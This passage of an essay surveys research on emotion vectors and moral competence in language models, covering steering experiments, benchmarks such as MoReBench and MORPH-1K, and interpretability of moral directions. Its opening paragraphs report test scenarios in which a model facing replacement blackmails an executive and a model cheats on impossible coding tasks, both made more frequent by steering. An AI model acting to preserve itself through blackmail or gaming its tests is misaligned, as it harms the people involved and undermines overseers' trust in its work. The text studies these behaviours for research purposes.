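This is good evidence that the vectors can influence the model's choices, but how they do so is less clear. Adding the "hostile" vector to the activity of formatting data might make the model treat the task as hostile, much as adding the word "maliciously" would. The vector would then have changed what the option was rather than how much the model valued it. The steering was also strong, with an added vector about half the size of the model's typical activations.

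Much weaker steering changed the model's behaviour in other tests. In one scenario, an early version of the model played an email assistant that its company was about to replace, and it discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example its reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so the vector must have changed more than the tone.

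Blackmail and programming have little in common, so these effects generalise across situations. But they don't divide neatly into good and bad. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail rarer. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage.

### Whose emotions are they?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions, meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They don't claim that it feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A separate detector, trained to look for lasting emotions, did well on the kinds of dialogue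 it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotion in them. The researchers suggest that the model may draw on earlier parts of a conversation when needed, without maintaining a mood in between.

The same vectors are active for Claude (the model's own character), the user and people in stories. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, thinks this suggests that the vectors are closer to beliefs about someone's emotions than to emotions. An actor has to keep track of his character's pain, but he isn't in pain himself. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, similarly compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about his character's emotions affect how he behaves.

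This difference matters a lot for whether the model could suffer, and less for evaluative sensitivity. If representing Claude as alarmed leads the model to warn someone about an overdose, the danger has affected what the model does. But if the sensitivity belongs to a role, it may disappear when the role changes. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found preferences in language models that depended on which character the model was playing. A model that objects to cruelty as Claude might stop objecting when a user persuades it to play someone else.

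### Later experiments and criticisms

Other researchers have found emotion vectors in smaller models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction in two models that anyone can download. The main way in which the vectors differed correlated with human ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are, at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 for Claude. They didn't test steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

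So emotion vectors aren't unique to Claude. But a model can arrange emotion words from positive to negative without having emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that a simple program for comparing word meanings might produce a similar arrangement. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering doesn't settle whether a model has emotions either, since a concept that helps a model predict text will also affect the text it produces. For example, a model that has learned from human stories that desperate characters cheat may cheat when researchers make it represent its character as desperate.

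In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) require an emotion to reorganise how a system works, but not to be felt or to involve a biological body. Fear, for example, narrows your attention, speeds up your decisions, affects what you remember, and lasts for a while. They say that Claude's emotion vectors do nothing like this, because the model's computation has the same structure each time it produces a piece of text. That doesn't follow, because an emotion vector could shift the model's attention without any change in structure. In this kind of network, how much weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on its activations.

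It is still an open question whether the vectors shift attention, because, as Williams points out, nobody tested this in the main studies. He describes a method from animal research that might be adapted to do so. Animals learn to approach one cue for a reward and to avoid another that signals punishment, and are then shown a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state more often treat it as a signal of punishment. Researchers could steer a model with the "afraid" vector and see whether it interprets an ambiguous message as more threatening.

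There is more evidence about preference and action, including several 2026 experiments that Williams reviews. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending conversations, and the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they said made them less happy. This looks like avoidance, but the models may just have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both their reports and their use of the tool. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracked how much a model favoured a task. Adding it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. This didn't work in a larger model, and removing the direction from the first model barely changed its ordinary choices. So a direction can influence a model's choices without being what those choices normally depend on.

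The experiment closest to Railton's account is by Han and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad squares. The direction they found for bad squares was also active when the model got mathematics questions wrong. Adding it made models doubt their own answers and refuse more requests, even if they had never been trained on the maze. The models therefore seem to have a general representation of things going well or badly. But Williams notes there is no evidence that they learn from it, as the affective system is supposed to, because the reward changes the model directly during training. The direction also seems to represent how well the model is doing relative to its goals, which it could do accurately even if those goals were immoral.

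### From danger to injustice

According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the vectors may stand for kinds of situation, and match emotion words only because people use emotional language to describe situations. This is a problem for the claim that Claude has emotions, but may help the claim that it can represent value. A vector that stood for danger rather than fear would have the evaluative content that perceptual theorists attribute to fear, without being an emotion. It would lack that content if it stood only for something that tends to accompany danger, such as someone taking a large amount of something.

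Even if a vector represents danger, it may not help a model recognise injustice. You can know that 8,000 mg of paracetamol is dangerous without knowing anything about how people ought to treat each other. In the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, the closest example to indignation involves a user who wants to keep young, low-income players spending money on a mobile game. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would exploit vulnerable people, and became less active as it refused. This is suggestive, but it is a single example, which the researchers chose from the transcripts where the vector was most active. The model's reasoning also contained many words like "exploit", which often accompany anger.

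A better test would vary injustice the way the Tylenol messages varied danger. You could tell the model that a father sent his son to bed without supper for breaking a plate, and change only whether the boy dropped it by accident or threw it at his sister. The 171 words include "indignant" and "outraged", so vectors for them already exist.

If "indignant" were more active when the boy had dropped the plate by accident, we would still need to know what training had made the vector respond to. People write indignantly about parking tickets they deserved, and people in homophobic societies have written indignantly about gay couples. In one of the model's stories for "angry", a man is furious to learn that the neighbour who talked him into sharing the cost of snow clearing is worth $8 million. Both a reader and a model can tell that he is angry without deciding whether the neighbour wronged him.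 If Prinz is right that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, these vectors probably represent anger and indignation as people describe them, because the model first learned such concepts to predict what people write. People's anger is only correlated with injustice. The model may also represent injustice itself somewhere in its activations, but measuring its vector for anger wouldn't show whether it does.

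## What do tests show about which moral features language models pick up?

We can also look at what a model says and does for signs that it picks up on injustice. But if you ask a model about the toddler's punishment and it points out that the boy dropped his ice cream by accident, it may be responding to the accident, or it may be repeating what people usually write about such scenes. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that the process behind its moral answers resembles the reasoning those answers seem to express.

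They therefore distinguish moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them based on morally relevant considerations. A pupil who copies a classmate's sums performs well but won't know what to do when the numbers change. An article from UAB, where one of the authors works, gives the example of allocating organs for transplant. A hospital that wanted a model's help with this would need to know how the model would handle patients unlike any in its training text.

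A model may perform well by tracking features that only correlate with wrongness, but to be competent it must track at least the features that make an act wrong. Haas and colleagues call for tests designed to expose a lack of competence, as well as tests that could confirm it.

### Hiding the features that matter

Most test scenarios make the morally relevant features easier for a model to identify. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that scenario writers leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a question that signals a moral choice. They call the relevant features of such scenarios "pre-highlighted".

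In the first experiment, six models and some members of the public responded to 12 scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, drew a conclusion and identified what other information would help. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the human respondents at picking out the relevant features, and none did worse.

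The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, which hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than people at picking out the features, and the other three did about as well as people. Once they had a list of features, all six did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

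The differences are modest, though Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. If you convert their statistics into win rates, GPT-4o, the best model in the first experiment, would beat the human response about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the worst in the second, about 41% of the time. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers used only the best human response to each scenario.

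The experiments also differed in more than the hidden details. The models could have seen the published scenarios in training, but not the new ones. The study is therefore some evidence that models from early 2025 relied on loaded words, which are only correlated with wrongness, but the other differences may also have affected the results. Newer models have since replaced all six models in the study.

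The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than anyone else in the second experiment. Perhaps philosophers are no better at noticing what matters, or perhaps they are and the judges couldn't tell. If the judges couldn't tell, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

### A sad story before the question

A stricter test is to add something morally irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave models a moral question along with one of 30 unrelated short stories (ten emotionally positive, ten negative and ten neutral). According to a summary in Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), adding a story could shift the models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the moral scenario wasn't very ambiguous.

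The mood of an unrelated story doesn't even correlate with wrongness. A model that judges someone more harshly after a sad story is more like a person whose bad mood makes them more indignant.

Some models were much more susceptible than others. Part of the study used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Negative stories significantly changed how often Qwen3-4B blamed the writer. Gemma 3 4B's verdicts after a positive story differed from its verdicts after no story, but not significantly from those after a neutral story, so the mood may not have caused the change. Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in how often they blamed or cleared the writer.

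These results show only net changes, so a model whose verdicts changed equally often in both directions would look unaffected. It is also hard to say what they imply about today's models, because three of the four models tested were very small and GPT-4.1, the most capable, is now old.

### High-minded reasons

One way to try to find out what a model's choice depends on is to ask for its reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons 13 models gave in six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. The researchers used an AI judge to sort more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stage is about avoiding punishment, the fourth is about following society's rules, and the highest is about universal principles.

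The judge put 86% of the responses in the top two stages. Only about 20% of human responses usually belong there, and about half belong in stage 4. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them. They point out that the average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61. For most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed, but some models gave higher-stage reasons for choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in large models with extra training in reasoning.

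The mismatch is hard to interpret because a choice may not belong to any particular stage. Heinz might refuse to steal the drug because he is afraid of the police, or because he thinks everyone depends on the law. Giving reasons from the same stage in every dilemma also doesn't show that a model ignores the details. Someone who always argues from people's rights can still notice that different cases involve different rights.

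Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument may be partly circular, since companies train models to use much the same language that Kohlberg ranked highest. So the study is a good reason not to treat talk of human dignity as evidence of moral competence. But it provides little evidence about which features the models' choices depended on, because the researchers didn't vary those features within a dilemma.

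### Writing the marking scheme

Another test compares a model's answers with points that experts think a good answer should cover. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas and had experts write a rubric of such points for each one. When an AI judge marked models' answers against these rubrics, even the best models scored only about 60–75%.

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that this comparison was unfair because the experts had to list every point that mattered, while the models had to write an essay, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write rubrics too. For a sample of 100 dilemmas, the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6–89.0% of what was in the human rubrics, compared with 68–72% for the same models' essays.

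Small, old models did nearly as well. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the human rubrics, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its essays scored only 53.5%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally in these cases. But a long list may easily cover many points, since an item like "Considers the effects on everyone involved" would suit almost any dilemma. A useful comparison would be how much of a human rubric is covered by a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma. If that were 70%, 86% would be much less impressive.

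Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics for a dilemma. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics had 5,748 such points and the humans' had 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. Zhu and Lazar think the ratio would be higher for a typical dilemma, because they chose dilemmas where the humans seemed to have the most to add.

However, many of the models' extra points weren't about what makes an act right or wrong. Of the 5,748 points, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. The models made only slightly more points than the humans about consequences, duties, rights and roles (1,448 to 1,330). The humans more often mentioned effects on someone's career, finances or reputation (152 points to 85), while the models more often mentioned deception or manipulation (185 to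 23).

Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the human-written criteria that were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score for the models' essays rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The new criteria may be fairer, since a good essay can argue in more than one way. But specific criteria often test whether a model has noticed what matters in the case, so making them more general also makes the test less demanding.

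The study shows that models can name most of the considerations experts name, at least when someone else has written up the dilemma. This is evidence that they can recognise base features. But a model could name every consideration in a rubric and still give them no weight when it acts.

### Adding noise to a thousand cases

The tests so far rely on people or AI judges to decide which answers are good. People are expensive, and to trust an AI judge you would have to know already that it can tell what matters morally. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, try to avoid both. They reason that if you add something morally irrelevant to a scenario, a model should still list the same morally relevant features. Their test, which came out in July 2026, is called MORPH-1K and works as follows:

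1. GPT-5.4 wrote thousands of short scenarios, each about one or two kinds of moral concern, such as harm, cheating or betrayal. The researchers kept 1,000 of them.
2. The researchers added three kinds of distraction. They put one of Shaw's stories before the scenario, added irrelevant details to the scenario itself, or put an unrelated chat before it. Since the stories could be positive, negative or neutral, this made five noisy conditions.
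3. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each version. Each model did this three times, and the researchers combined its lists.
4. A separate program turned each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers found each feature's closest match in the model's list for the other version, and averaged how similar these matches were. The highest possible score is 1.

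To establish what a bad score would look like, the researchers also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated scenarios, which should have little in common. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, with an overall mean of 0.61. They used each model's own average as its baseline. If a model's lists for the noisy and clean versions of a scenario were no more alike than that, there would be no evidence that it was picking out the same features.

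All eight models scored well above their floors in every condition, with average scores between 0.80 and 0.86. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 scored highest. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model from 2024, to check that the measure could detect failure. It scored at or below the floor in several conditions.

The noise usually changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this is mostly because the models divided up the same content differently, but they accept that some changes could be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect.

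Suppose, for example, that a model lists ten features of the toddler's punishment. After you add an irrelevant story, nine still have matches that score 0.86, but the tenth, that the boy dropped his ice cream by accident, has disappeared, and its closest match scores only 0.61. The average is still 0.835, so the model would pass easily even though it had lost the fact that settles the case.

### Stable but wrong

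Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, since a model could give the same generic list every time. The floor partly guards against this, because such a model's lists for unrelated scenarios would also be alike, making its floor high.

But the floor can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. The detector that labels any scene with shouting as unjust would give the same labels if you added remarks about the weather to every scene, and it would still be wrong about quiet cruelty and loud play.

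Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier research to show that models identify the right moral features in clean scenarios. But much of that research used scenarios with pre-highlighted features, and MORPH-1K has the same weakness. Its scenarios were selected partly by how strongly their words are associated with morality, and the noisy versions keep those words. So a model could do well by responding to words like "cruel" and "betray" rather than to the cruelty or betrayal they describe.

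This may explain why the two studies by Kilov's group reached such different conclusions. The 2025 study removed loaded words and added irrelevant details, while the 2026 study only added irrelevant details. Models may handle irrelevant details well but do worse without loaded words. Or the newer models may be better. We can't tell, because the two studies have no models in common. MORPH-1K shows that models from the first half of 2026 could ignore several kinds of irrelevant material when asked to name what matters. Finding out whether they were tracking the right things would also require changing the things that matter.

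### Changing the price and the wording

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) describes a test that changes both the facts of a case and its wording, and measures what models choose rather than what they list. In one scenario, a model handles technical support for a smart-home company that wants it to recommend upgrades to customers who need them. The model is helping a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They also worded each version in five ways without changing the facts, and ran each combination 100 times. The other two scenarios involved a chemical leak and a financial company's privacy policy.

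The price often affected the models' recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% of the time at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly responded to the price. Across the nine models and three scenarios, rising stakes mostly moved choices in one direction or left them unchanged. A model that ignores the stakes also counts as consistent, which makes this result less impressive.

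Wording also affected the models' choices. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one scenario while keeping the stakes fixed changed how often the model chose an option by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always chose the option under one wording and almost never chose it under another.

A change of 99 points means that the wording determined the choice. The researchers designed the scenarios so that both choices were defensible, and small things can tip a close decision, but someone who was undecided would waver under both wordings. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios are too few to support such a general claim, but they do show that a model's choices can depend both on a base feature, such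 as what an upgrade would cost a pensioner, and on the wording.

The researchers also ran versions in which everyone agreed on what the model should do. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally gave customers the details they asked for instead of just sending them a link. In one version, the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. The model sometimes gave the details anyway. Nobody benefits from being told something false, so the model was treating openness as a reason without much grasp of why openness matters.

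These results are compatible with the stability that MORPH-1K found. A model might list the customer's tight budget every time you ask what matters, but give it more or less weight depending on how you phrase the situation. It would then be good at recognising the feature but unreliable at treating it as a reason.

### Can a model defend its choice?

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, the same team (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave the same nine models 200 difficult dilemmas and questioned them about their moral verdicts. An AI judge identified the kind of argument each model used and asked the questions that kind of argument invites. For example, a model that argued from consequences might have to say how likely those consequences were.

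Most of the models defended themselves well. The judges found a failure of some kind in 18.2% of the defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of those. The models usually failed by hedging and rarely by contradicting themselves. Henselmans and colleagues take this as evidence against a strong version of the facsimile problem, on which a model that only imitates moral reasoning should be unable to defend the steps of its argument when questioned.

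But the models that defended their verdicts so well are the ones whose choices changed with the wording. A good barrister can defend either side of a case, so a good defence of a verdict is weak evidence about what produced it. The study also found a mismatch between the reasoning models wrote before their verdicts and the justifications they gave afterwards. For every model the researchers could test, the main argument was of a different kind in at least 20% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications.

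Some of these mismatches may come from the judge, which had to pick one main argument from texts that could contain several. The researchers also saw only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, and they left out GPT-5.4's because it was encrypted. Even so, if you read only a model's justification, you may get the wrong idea of which features it considered most important.

### Moral directions inside models

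A model's stated reasons are an uncertain guide, so it makes sense to look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, first released in January 2026, examined 14 older models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used five kinds of moral concern from a theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

The researchers found a direction for each kind of concern by comparing about 200 scenarios about it with scenarios about other things, much as others had found Claude's emotion vectors. Some of the comparison scenarios were about breaches of convention, such as bad manners, so the directions could separate moral wrongs from conventional ones. Semler counts that ability as part of having moral concepts.

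The researchers tested the directions on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In the seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions picked out the right posts better than chance, though only slightly better in the weakest cases. For example, given one post about loyalty and one comparison post, the direction might rank them correctly little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

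So the models already had these directions before they were trained as assistants. That later training made the direction for care much clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. The models developed an organised representation of moral concerns without anyone labelling acts as right or wrong for them, which counts against Graff's picture of moral training as attaching labels to situations.

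The researchers also steered the models with these directions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, steering shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire steadily, as expected. Steering towards care, for example, increased the weight given to care in a model's answers. In some models, the researchers could break a direction down into more specific features. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature for care responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress.

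A feature that responds to suffering comes closer to tracking a base feature of cruelty than a vector for anger does, because suffering is part of what makes cruel acts wrong. But the suffering feature might be just as active for a nurse's painful injection as for a beating. The direction for fairness may also respond to any text about fairness, whether or not anyone was treated unfairly. The test with the boy who breaks a plate would help settle this too.

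The steering results also concern models' stated values, which may not match their behaviour. A more telling experiment would suppress the distress feature while a model decides whether to sell the upgrade to the elderly customer. If the price then stopped affecting the model's decision but the model could still do the sums, that would be some evidence that the feature helps turn what the model recognises into a reason for acting.
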